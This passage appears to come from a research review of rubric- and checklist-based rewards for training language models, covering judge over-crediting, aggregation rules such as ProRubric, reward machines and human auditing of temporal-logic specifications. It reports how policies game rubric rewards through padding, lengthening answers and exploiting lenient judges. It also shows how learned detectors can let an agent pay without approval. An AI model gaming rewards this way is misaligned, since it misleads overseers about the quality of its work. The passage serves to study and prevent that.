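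Leaving out criteria at random might help because it makes the training signal noisier for a trick that satisfies one criterion than for a response that is better in many ways. Suppose two responses are both 4 points above their group's average, one because of a single criterion and the other because of 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both keep an average lead of 2 points, but the standard deviation of that lead is 2 for the first response and 1 for the second. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this explanation as motivation and do not claim to have established the mechanism.

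The trained models had up to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much, was used to check progress on new questions. These results are for the 8-billion-parameter size, as scored by the stronger judge. Late training means steps 400 to 600, and over-credited criteria are those that only the training judge accepted.

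| | Medicine, full rubric | Medicine, about 50% dropped | Science, full rubric | Science, about 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score during training | 31.2 | 31.5 | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| Average score late in training | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Over-credited criteria late in training | 40.4% | 37.2% | 37.3% | 29.5% |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, training on the full rubric and stopping at the best moment would have given a score of 67.5, well above the 57.4 that dropout averaged late in training. The method is therefore most useful to developers who can't tell when to stop. The training judge still over-credited 30% to 37% of criteria, and each setting again had only one run. Xia and colleagues independently tested the method on a 4-billion-parameter model and found gains of 1.3 to 4.2 points late in training on four benchmarks. Their best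 scores also improved, by about 2 to 4 points.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect of dropping criteria at random. If three criteria ask for the same thing, dropping each with a 50% chance removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues got better results by grouping similar criteria and dropping each group as a unit.

### Finding the missing criteria

Dropping criteria cannot make up for one that was never written. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches for missing criteria before training starts. One language model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, such as one that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places the city in Asia. If a separate quality judge confirms that the answer has a serious defect, another model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model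 approves the new criteria. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

On nine sets of paired answers, the revised rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. The gain came from better criteria rather than longer lists, since the rubrics hardly grew (on one benchmark, from an average of 4.36 criteria to 4.66). Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing an actual bad answer.

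Policies trained on the revised rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, though often by small margins. Qwen3-4B's length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark was 42.4% with the revised rubrics, 41.7% with the original rubrics, and 40.0% before training. The study did not track a stronger judge's scores during training, so it provides only indirect evidence that the revised rubrics resist exploitation.

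*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) adds criteria while the policy trains. For each prompt, a language model compares eight pairs of responses, each with one from the current policy and one from an earlier version, and writes new criteria for differences the rubric does not cover. In the paper's example, the original rubric for a chemistry question rewards only the statement that carbon dioxide turns limewater milky. It gives equal marks to two answers that include this statement, although one adds that the test is specific to carbon dioxide and the other adds an irrelevant fact about acids.

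They support the method with a bound. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria, some of them missing from the rubric. If the judge grades correctly, the error in the direction of each policy update is at most

√E[‖∇ log π‖²] · Σ |w| (over the missing criteria),

where the first factor measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters. If the missing criteria have weights 3 and 2, finding the first lowers the sum from 5 to 2. This limits how bad the error can be, but does not guarantee that each addition reduces it. The assumption of a weighted sum also excludes cases such as two omissions that are misleading only together.

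Training on the new criteria instead of fixed criteria written by people raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 46.4% to 55.0%. The length-adjusted rate rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so longer answers may account for much of the gain. Adding the same general criteria to every prompt lowered the unadjusted rate to 44.4%, which suggests that the missing criteria differ between prompts.

Xia and colleagues take a third approach and use a single reward model to compensate for criteria missing from the rubric. They subtract the part of its score that the rubric's scores can predict and add the remainder to the reward. In this hybrid reward, the rubric covers the criteria people wrote down and the learned score covers some of the rest.

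### Which parts of the objection survive

The claim about unverified detectors is well supported. A judge can pass a reasonable test before training, but once a policy optimises against it, most of the new credit it gives can be undeserved. Developers can do more to reduce this problem than any other the objection raises. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with a stronger judge cut the undeserved credits to about a seventh and stopped them from rising. Policies also over-optimise against single reward models, so this result alone does not favour either design.

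The claim about omissions also holds, and is harder to address. Even with the strong judge, the policy's rubric score rose while its overall rating fell. Methods for finding missing criteria help, but each relies on a learned overall judgement: a quality judge that confirms defects, a model that selects which differences matter, or a single reward model. To that extent, the critics are right that the unwritten part of the requirement has moved again, this time into that judgement. In the first two methods, however, the judgement produces a written criterion that people can read, correct or reject before the policy trains on it.

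None of these studies tested the third claim, that an itemised score makes people overconfident. But they show that such a score can be very wrong. Late in the medical run with the full rubric, the training judge's score on new questions reached 72%, about 44 points above the stronger judge's.

The office agent's *misleading* detector might fail differently from the judges described here, which erred mostly by giving credit too readily when checking whether a response contained something good. In the medical and science runs of Yang, Guo and colleagues, the training judge wrongly withheld credit on at most 3.1% of criteria. Under the honesty rule, the detector checks for a fault, so a bias toward "yes" would cause false alarms rather than missed deception. Developers would have to measure the rates of both errors on the trained agent's own reports.

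## Checklists against single scores, and the effect of the combining rule

Several studies have trained the same language model once with a list of criteria and once with a single score. Both rewards have faults, but these comparisons show which one trains the better model, at least on the tests used in each study. Some studies also keep the criteria fixed and change only the rule for combining them, and the choice of rule matters a great deal.

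### Rules added to a reward model

In the earliest of these comparisons, Mu and colleagues at OpenAI trained three models about the size of GPT-4. The first used only a reward model for helpfulness. The second used a reward model that had also learned from people's ratings of replies to unsafe requests. The third used the helpfulness reward model plus rules the researchers had written. Evaluators who did not know which model wrote each reply then checked for disallowed content and needless refusals.

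| Reward | Replies without disallowed content | Acceptable requests not refused | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model alone | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Reward model with human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness model plus rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rules beat the human ratings by 5.4 points on the combined score, which weights both columns equally, but a developer who cares mainly about disallowed content would choose the human ratings. The rules lead the helpfulness model alone by only 1.3 points, and each score has a standard error of 0.7 or 0.8.

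Human ratings also required more labelling. When Mu and colleagues cut them to 518 replies, the number they had labelled to tune the rules' grader, the resulting policy did slightly worse on both measures than the policy trained with the rules. But the design with rules also kept a single reward model, so this is evidence for adding rules to a reward model, not for replacing it.

### A checklist for each instruction

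*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested replacing a reward model with checklists. A 72-billion-parameter model wrote a list of yes-or-no requirements for each of 130,000 instructions from real chatbot conversations. The same model scored replies on each requirement, with help from small programs where code could check the answer exactly. The researchers used the weighted average of these scores to pick the better of two replies, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer the winners.

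They repeated the training with two leading reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and with the same 72-billion judge giving one overall score.

| Benchmark | Before training | Skywork | ArmoRM | Judge without checklist | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
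| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 36.2 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 33.4 | 37.1 |

Only the checklist improved scores on every benchmark. The first three benchmarks test whether a reply obeys explicit constraints, like those a checklist contains. Skywork did better than the checklist on the two tests of general chat, by 4.4 points on AlpacaEval. The claim in the paper's title therefore holds for following detailed instructions but is too broad in general.

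The judge without a checklist is the closest comparison for the checklist method, because it used the same model and the same number of sampled scores. The checklist method beat it on all five benchmarks. Part of this lead came from the programs, but even without them the checklist method scored 73.8 on FollowBench, against 70.3 for the judge without a checklist.

Two details weaken the result as evidence about optimisation. The policy learned from a fixed set of reply pairs, so it could not search for new replies that the judge would wrongly score highly. Even so, early versions sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer. Viswanathan and colleagues responded by adding a requirement to every list, with the maximum weight, that the reply address the request directly, contain no excess material and suit the request's context, which is close to an overall judgement.

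Accuracy on RewardBench, a fixed test of whether reward models pick the better of two responses, would have predicted a different winner. Skywork scored 98.1 on reasoning and 93.0 on safety, while the checklist scored 88.5 and 71.4. Other rubrics do better on such tests. *Open Rubric System* (2026), using a judge with 235 billion parameters, reports an average of 89.4 over several of them, against 84.3 for a newer Skywork model. As with the story-writing judges that were more accurate but trained worse writers, neither ranking shows how a policy will behave after training.

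### A judge that reads the list and gives one score

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of using a rubric. In *explicit aggregation*, the judge decides each criterion separately and a formula takes the weighted average of the verdicts, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. In *implicit aggregation*, the judge reads all the criteria and gives one score from 1 to 10.

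"Rubrics as Rewards" trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical prompts and about 20,000 science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Compared with a plain rating from 1 to 10, the best rubric reward produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but stronger evidence, because that test is not graded with a rubric.

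A smaller experiment shows where the medical gain came from. It used 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing.

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Plain rating | 23.9 |
| Rating by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8 |

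The rubric added 8.1 points without a reference answer and 4.2 points with one. Much of the 12-point gap between the plain rating and the best rubric therefore comes from the information in the reference answer, which the plain rating did not use. Neither baseline was a reward model trained on comparisons, so the study provides little evidence about such models.

All the rubrics in this table used implicit aggregation, which was also the stronger method overall in the main experiments. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights easier to interpret but brittle. The written criteria clearly helped, but the method that used them best produced a single score that nobody can recompute from separate verdicts.

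### When holistic judging wins

A larger, more recent experiment supports a similar conclusion about aggregation. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (NAVER, 2026) describes training a medical model from Gemma-4-31B on simulated consultations. NAVER compared explicit and implicit aggregation for 200 steps, using rubrics that another model had written in advance.

| Measure | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
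| HealthBench Hard | 56.2 | 50.5 |
| HealthBench Hard, adjusted for length | 3.8 | 31.9 |
| HealthBench Professional | 68.3 | 64.1 |
| HealthBench Professional, adjusted for length | 44.6 | 53.5 |
| Positive criteria met during training | 89.6% | 72.9% |

Explicit aggregation scored higher than implicit aggregation on the raw benchmark, but much lower once the benchmark penalised long answers, as its answers had grown to about twice the length. The team suggests that a holistic judge stops raising its score when satisfying another criterion no longer changes its overall assessment, whereas a sum rises with every criterion satisfied. The team chose implicit aggregation for the final model. The size of its advantage depends on the length penalty, and most of the report's configurations had only one training run.

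Holistic judges can also be more accurate. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) tested four language models on judging how well a reference supported a candidate answer. With closely matched prompts, each model judged answers both by splitting them into separate claims and as a whole. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with long answers, holistic judging was 7.25 to 15.5 percentage points more accurate. On QAMPARI, whose questions have many correct answers, it was 1.75 to 7.0 points more accurate. On a third dataset, splitting was at least as accurate for every judge.

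On ASQA, the gap was in the partly supported answers, perhaps because checking each claim in an answer does not reveal what the answer leaves out. A rubric written in advance can include the missing content, so this result is stronger evidence against claim-by-claim checking than against checklists in general.

*From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed and changed only how they were weighted and combined. A plain weighted sum was the most accurate rule with one judge, while a different weighting gained 0.27 percentage points with another. These results seem to suggest that the combining rule hardly matters for ranking existing responses, which is what the study tested. The rule may matter more during training, because the policy can move towards whatever it rewards.

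### How easy items buy back a missed decision

Suppose a user reports crushing chest pain, and the rubric has six criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call emergency services | 8 | yes | no |
| Explains that this could be a heart attack | 3 | yes | yes |
| Lists other warning signs | 3 | no | yes |
| Asks about current medicines | 2 | no | yes |
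| Suggests resting | 2 | no | yes |
| Suggests keeping a symptom diary | 2 | no | yes |

Answer A scores 11/20 = 0.55 and answer B scores 12/20 = 0.60. Training would therefore favour B, which omits the decision that matters, even though the rubric includes that decision and the judge made no mistakes.

The weights in a checklist's formula may differ from the effective weights. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that judges often return a probability for each criterion, and that the gap between their scores for success and failure varies by criterion. If meeting one criterion moves the judge's score from 0.1 to 0.9 and meeting another moves it from 0.4 to 0.6, the first counts four times as much even if the formula weights them equally.

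*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a method called ProRubric that limits compensation by grouping criteria that belong together. Let qᵢ be 1 if the response complies with criterion i, and let Wₖ be the total weight of group k. The reward is

R = Σₖ (Wₖ · product of qᵢ in group k) / Σₖ Wₖ.

Suppose the first two chest-pain criteria form one group, with weight 11, and the other four form a second group, with weight 9. Answer A still scores 0.55, but answer B falls to 0.45 because its explanation gets no credit without the call to emergency services.

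Grouping also changes what is worth learning. If pᵢ is the probability of meeting criterion i and criteria succeed independently, a small increase in pᵢ raises the expected reward at the rate

(Wₖ / ΣW) · (product of the other probabilities in the group).

Suppose the policy advises calling emergency services 20% of the time and explains the danger 90% of the time. Under the sum, advising the call 10 percentage points more often raises the score by 0.04, and the same increase for the explanation raises it by 0.015. Under grouping, the gains are about 0.050 and 0.011. Grouping therefore rewards improvement in the advice more, and improvement in the explanation less until the advice improves.

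### The same criteria under different rules

The ProRubric study trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts and evaluated it with two measures. *Coverage* is the ordinary HealthBench score, based on detailed criteria for each case. *Appropriateness* is based on criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both. Results for trained models are averages over three runs.

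| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Sum, critical criteria given triple weight | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Sum, maximum length halved | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
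| Full ProRubric method | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |

Training on the sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and lowered appropriateness by 28.1. Neither heavier weights for critical criteria nor shorter answers reversed this drop. One policy trained on the sum answered the prompt "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which requires that verbose text not distract from the referral. The ProRubric policy answered with 5,277 characters and met both.

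Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, or about a third. This supports the case for explicit structure, since the same requirements produced better answers under a better combining rule. Scoring the whole list holistically recovered 10.7 points, or 38%, which supports the case for joint judgement. Both methods also achieved higher coverage than summing the criteria.

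The difference between these two recoveries is small compared with the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of 3.6 points for the grouped version. With a different judge, GPT-5.6-luna, grouping scored slightly higher, at 22.4 against 21.6. But in an 8-billion-parameter model, holistic scoring had a clearer lead, at 47.6 against about 40.9. Overall, the evidence slightly favours the holistic score.

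Even the grouped version relied on joint judgement. The prompt told the judge that every criterion in a group must hold, and the judge returned one verdict for the group. The formula therefore describes what the judge was supposed to do, not a multiplication done in software. The study did not try multiplying separate verdicts, which might work better because judges often accept a response that meets only part of a compound requirement, or might make rewards too rare.

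The full method rewrites each group as a short description and adds a *failure clause*, such as that the answer fails if it delays urgent care. Removing most of these clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points. Even with them, the method ended 17.3 points below the untrained model. It also lengthened answers, because the reward is still a sum across groups.

One of the study's rubrics shows how far success in some groups can still offset failure in another. For a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric condensed 32 criteria into four groups: recognising an emergency (weight 59), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). An answer that fails the emergency group and passes the others earns 174/233, or about 0.75. Grouping stops trivial items in the emergency group from making up for a wrong urgent decision, but a long list of possible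 diagnoses still can.

The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measured the change in reward. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points under the sum, lowered it by 0.3 under verbatim grouping, and raised it by 2.2 under ProRubric. Deleting the key advice lowered the reward by only 0.9, 0.8 and 2.2 points respectively, while a harmless paraphrase changed each reward by about 1 point. Grouping thus removed much of the reward for padding but barely lowered the reward when key advice was missing, probably because many groups had already failed and a further failure had no effect.

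### Missing criteria, uncertain measures and a simpler rival

Mahmoud and colleagues attributed a similar decline to what their rubrics left out, and both explanations can be true. The ProRubric researchers also tested a version that still summed the scores but added one criterion, which required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as verbatim grouping achieved. With the same criterion, ProRubric reached 43.1 and holistic scoring 44.1. The added criterion closely matches what the physician criteria test, which gave it an advantage on this measure, but the result shows that better combining rules and better vocabularies can help together.

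The size of the original fall is less certain than its direction. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65). A judge from the same family as the training judge measured a fall of only 8.2 points. When judges from two model families compared whole answers without a rubric, both preferred the untrained medical model to the one trained on the sum, but they disagreed about whether ProRubric had improved on the untrained model.

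Imitation did better than any of these rewards in medicine. The researchers fine-tuned the model on written answers, each the highest-scoring of six under a rubric. This raised appropriateness to 66.3, above the untrained model, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. The researchers used the rubric only to choose examples, so the policy never optimised against it. Performance fell elsewhere, including by 5.7 points on a medical examination benchmark.

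### Science, dialogue and writing

To compare domains, the study scored answers on four general criteria, including relevance and lack of repetition. The changes from the untrained model vary widely.

| Domain | Sum of separate criteria | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In dialogue, both verbatim grouping and holistic scoring removed most of the drop. In science, neither recovered more than 3.2 points, so most of ProRubric's improvement there depended on rewriting the criteria as well as grouping them. Many science criteria require a derivation, so a policy cannot satisfy them just by mentioning the right term. The policy elaborated instead, and its answers became more complete but less focused. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred these answers to the untrained model's in 262 of 300 pairs, while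 GPT-5.6-luna mostly preferred the untrained model's.

On ResearchQA, a science benchmark that rewards breadth, the plain sum beat ProRubric by 62.9 to 61.1. Compensation is harmless when each extra item adds value. The study does not explain why writing improved under every rule. It also cannot separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the rubric, because science rubrics average 7.5 criteria per question, while those in the other domains average 27 to 32.

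### Prerequisites in temporal rules

*RubricCraft* (2026) describes rubric scores as extending rewards compiled from temporal logic to open-ended tasks. The medical results suggest that a plain sum loses part of what those rewards can express. In the office machine, a payment counts towards the final +1 only after approval, and one misleading message leads to *failed*, no matter how many polite or complete reports the agent writes.

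This protection comes from the rewards on the transitions, not from temporal logic. Suppose engineers make learning easier by giving a reward of 0.3 for getting approval, 0.3 for making the payment and 0.4 for reporting honestly, with no penalty for failure. An agent that gets approval, makes the payment and then misleads the user keeps 0.6. The machine still enforces the order of events, but the total reward is now a sum of the rewards for each step.

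Strict prerequisites have drawbacks too. When ProRubric merged all the criteria into one group, every response received the same reward in about two thirds of the sets sampled for a prompt, which left GRPO nothing to learn from in those sets. The robot that never found a reward without progress estimates had the same problem.

Detector errors are another drawback. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to mark which criteria depend on others, then compared a flat sum with hard and soft prerequisites. The scores are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over three runs.

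| Combining rule | HealthBench sample | WritingBench | PLawBench (law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat sum | 56.7 | 74.1 | 68.4 |
| Hard prerequisites | 54.6 | 72.5 | 65.0 |
| Soft prerequisites | 62.9 | 79.6 | 75.2 |

The ranking was the same with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Hard prerequisites did worse than no structure, perhaps because one wrong verdict can erase deserved credit. But these benchmarks mostly measure coverage, so they might not reveal the kind of harm the physician criteria exposed.

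In the soft version, a criterion with one prerequisite receives

p · (q + (1 − q)λ),

where p is the judge's probability for the criterion, q the probability that the prerequisite holds, and λ the share of credit that survives if it does not. Suppose the office has no approval log, and a detector reading an ambiguous email gives a 45% chance of approval and a 90% chance of payment. A flat sum gives the payment a credit of 0.9, and a hard threshold at 50% gives it 0. With λ = 0.2, the value Lv and colleagues use for strong prerequisites, the credit is about 0.50. But that setting would also give 0.18 to a payment that certainly had no approval, which the office could not accept. With λ = 0, the credit is 0.405, the probability that both events occurred if they are independent. This is close to tracking probabilities over a reward machine's states.

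Other designs make only a few essential requirements hard prerequisites. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets the reward to zero if a response to an image question fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. The full method beat rewards for the final answer alone by an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points over 15 benchmarks, but it also changed how the judge worked, so the gain cannot be attributed to the prerequisites. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out banking tasks, also gives no reward if an agent fails a mandatory criterion. In its single-turn tasks, program checks can force certain criteria to fail but cannot by themselves make them pass. An office could likewise use its payment log to reject a bad episode without treating a clean log as proof of honesty.

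Order might also help with the medical failure directly. In one answer from the policy trained on the sum, the instruction to call emergency services first appeared after 2,165 characters. An unordered checklist gives the same credit wherever that instruction appears. A machine reading the answer sentence by sentence could enforce

(¬other_advice) W referral,

which forbids other advice until the referral has appeared. Both predicates would need detectors, but deciding whether a sentence contains a referral is much easier than deciding whether an entire answer is appropriate. The rule would apply only to emergencies, so another detector, or a person, would first have to recognise one.

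## Whether people and tests can audit the parts

Much of the case for explicit rules depends on people being able to check them. To do that, they must be able to work out what behaviour the rule permits and what each detector has learned to detect.

### Reading what a formula permits

Many papers call temporal logic easy for people to interpret, but few researchers have tested this. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such a claim. None included a test in which anyone except the authors interpreted a specification.

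Siu and colleagues then ran an experiment with signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for measured quantities with time limits on its operators, such as "always between steps 5 and 10". They showed 62 people a small game of capture the flag on a grid, in which a blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red agents. Each person saw 30 specifications with starting positions and chose one of three answers for each: every plan that satisfies the specification wins, no plan can satisfy it, or some plan satisfies it and still loses.

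People were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would give 33%, but half of the specifications were valid, so someone who approved all of them without reading would have scored about 50%.

The participants were usually right about valid specifications, but when a specification allowed the blue team to lose, they missed the problem more often than they caught it. Siu and colleagues suspect that people found one winning plan and stopped looking. The office machine that rewarded double payments had the same kind of fault. A reader who traces one approval, one payment and one report sees a deserved +1, and has to imagine a second payment to find the undeserved +1.

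Translating the formulas into indented English, or drawing them as decision trees, made no significant difference, although people preferred the English. Longer formulas were not significantly harder either, but none was very long (17 to 49 symbols). The 13 participants familiar with formal methods did a little better, but their confidence was equally high whether they were right or wrong.

This supports the critics' claim that exact logic can make people overconfident, but it is not conclusive. No comparison group judged the same plans from a single score, and the participants were new to the task and worked without software.

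Practice may not easily fix this problem. In a follow-up from the same laboratory, *STL: Still Tricky Logic (for System Validation, Even When Showing Your Work)*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's performance with active learning, a standard teaching method, but the logic remained tricky to use for validation, as the title indicates.

### Common misreadings

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied students and researchers who already knew linear temporal logic. Participants were good at translating formulas into English but made many mistakes translating English into formulas, especially with "eventually" and "until". They were also fairly good at deciding whether a given sequence satisfied a formula, though Siu and colleagues reanalysed the data and found signs of the same bias towards approval. Judging one sequence is easier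 than judging all possible plans, and these participants had more training and only two answers to choose from.

*Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two readings of "x until y". In both, x holds until y becomes true. The everyday English reading also requires x to stop holding at that moment, as when a shop is open until six. The logic does not require this. A manager who read the office's rule, (¬paid) W approved, in the everyday way would think the agent must pay as soon as approval is given, but the formula never requires a payment.

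Another of their examples, from the talk on *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Nelson and colleagues, 2025), concerns a light that turns on exactly once. With payments instead of lights, the correct formula is

¬paid U (paid ∧ ○□¬paid),

where ○ means "at the next step". A tempting but wrong version is

◇(paid ∧ ○□¬paid).

The wrong version requires only that some payment be the last one. A sequence of three payments satisfies it, so adding it would not prevent an office from paying twice.

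The version of the logic for finite sequences is also easy to get wrong. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024) studied both versions in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic (LTL)*. In the finite version, any claim about "the next step" is false at the last step, because there is no next step. Even the correct formula above would therefore reject an agent whose only payment came at the last step.

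Familiar names can also mislead readers. Siu and colleagues describe experiments by Vinter in which trained computer scientists fell back on everyday reasoning when a specification mentioned real-world things. This is some evidence for McDermott's advice to replace suggestive names with meaningless ones.

### What software can check

Supporters of explicit rules can reply that nobody needs to read a formula unaided. The office machine has three non-terminal states and eight possible labels, so a program can check all 24 combinations almost instantly. If an engineer asks whether any trajectory with two payments earns +1, the program will return one: approved, paid, paid, closed. Anyone can see that this is wrong, but the engineer first had to think of asking about double payments.

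A program can also check whether several requirements are consistent. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) presents a method for doing this in signal temporal logic. Consistency is a weak guarantee because consistent requirements can still conflict in some situations. For example, "every valid invoice must eventually be paid" and "no payment before approval" are consistent because an agent can satisfy both when the manager approves. If the manager never approves a valid invoice, the agent must break one of the requirements.

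Showing people examples instead of formulas is perhaps the most promising approach. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), software finds a formula by asking a teacher to label sequences and answer questions in ordinary language. For instance, of the two "exactly once" formulas, only the wrong one accepts the sequence "paid, paid, closed", so the teacher just has to say whether an agent should pay twice. People seem to be best at this kind of judgment, but the paper leaves tests with human users and noisy answers to future work.

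| Check | What software can settle | What people must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether some sequence satisfies all the rules | Whether the agent will be able to follow them in practice |
| Search for counterexamples | Whether any sequence breaks a stated property | Which properties to state |
| Simulation | What reward the rule gives in the episodes tried | Which episodes to try, and whether each reward is right |
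| Distinguishing examples | Where two candidate formulas disagree | Which formula gives the right verdict |

Some of these checks are also incomplete for continuous systems. POSTECH's *SMT-Based Model Checking for Signal Temporal Logic*, for example, guarantees its results only up to given bounds. But software can check every case in a small reward machine, so the low scores in the human experiments are more a reason to use such tools than to give up on explicit rules.

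Auditors can also search recorded behaviour. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a tool that lets laypeople, after about ten minutes of training, write queries about what an agent does and watch matching clips. Clips have an advantage over label sequences such as "approved, paid, closed" because they show the events themselves. A program that checks a formula against the labels does not check whether *approved* means that a manager approved.

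### Correct answers with the wrong meanings

A system can have a correct rule and give the right output on every training example, yet attach the wrong meanings to its predicates. Researchers call this a *reasoning shortcut*. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) explains it with handwritten digits. A neural network reads two digits from separate images, and a fixed rule adds them. The network learns only from the correct sums.

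Suppose there are two training examples: images of 4 and 5 with the sum 9, and images of 3 and 2 with the sum 5. The network might learn to read the digits correctly, but it might also read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. Both sums would still be correct, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5.

Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 readings fit the data, and only one is right. More examples can remove the ambiguity. The example 5 + 5 = 10 fixes the reading of 5 and therefore of 4, and 5 + 3 = 8 then fixes 3 and 2.

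Another remedy is to train on a second task with the same digits. Marconato and colleagues suggest the product, and state that only the correct reading then gives the right answers. This is wrong for these two examples. Swapping 4 and 5, or 2 and 3, changes neither the sum nor the product, so four readings remain. Asking whether the first digit is larger than the second, instead of asking for the product, would rule out the swaps but leave 15 readings. People can therefore easily overestimate how much they can learn about symbols from a rule that uses them.

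### A payment rule that loses its approval

The same thing can happen to a reward machine whose detectors learn only from final rewards. Take a machine with two predicates, *approved* and *paid*. At the end of an episode, it gives a reward of 1 if the agent has paid and did not pay before approval, and 0 otherwise. Its detectors receive three kinds of event as input: the agent opens the invoice, the manager approves it, and the agent pays. The events are unlabeled. The table shows two sets of labels that fit three recorded episodes.

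| What happens | Final reward | Intended labels | Shortcut labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent opens, manager approves, agent pays | 1 | none, approved, paid | approved, none, paid |
| Agent opens, manager approves | 0 | none, approved | approved, none |
| Agent opens | 0 | none | approved |

With either set of labels, the machine gives the correct reward in every episode. With the shortcut labels, however, *approved* means that the agent opened the invoice, so an agent that opens an invoice and pays it without asking anyone will earn a reward of 1.

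A single recording of an unapproved payment, with a reward of 0, would rule out this shortcut, but an office where everyone follows the rules may have no such recording. Writing the rule by hand did not provide the protection it seemed to offer against this gap. The engineers wrote the rule correctly, but the approval requirement still disappeared because the detector learned the wrong event.

A single reward model trained on these recordings could have the same blind spot, but it would have no label called *approved* that might falsely reassure its developers.

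Sometimes no amount of reward data can reveal that two detectors are swapped. If the finance manager and the head of department must both approve, in either order, the detectors for their approvals could be swapped without changing the reward in any possible episode. The swap would matter only if engineers reused one of the detectors, for example in a rule that requires the finance manager's approval alone.

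*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) describes a more alarming case of reuse. A car must stop for both red lights and pedestrians, so a detector that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still makes it stop correctly. Engineers then put the same detector in an ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency, and the ambulance drives at pedestrians.

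### Detectors trained through the machine

Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024), in *Neural Reward Machines*, deliberately trained detectors this way so that they could use a known task rule when nobody has labelled the events it mentions. They gave an agent the correct reward machine and a detector network with random weights. As the agent explored, they repeatedly adjusted the network so that the machine's predicted rewards matched the rewards the agent received. The agent's policy also used the machine's estimated state.

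The experiments used grid worlds like the one in *Visual Reward Machines*, where the agent saw either its coordinates or an image. Agents trained with the method did much better than agents with a recurrent network and no machine, and in many settings they came close to agents that received the true labels. The method is therefore useful when labels are unavailable.

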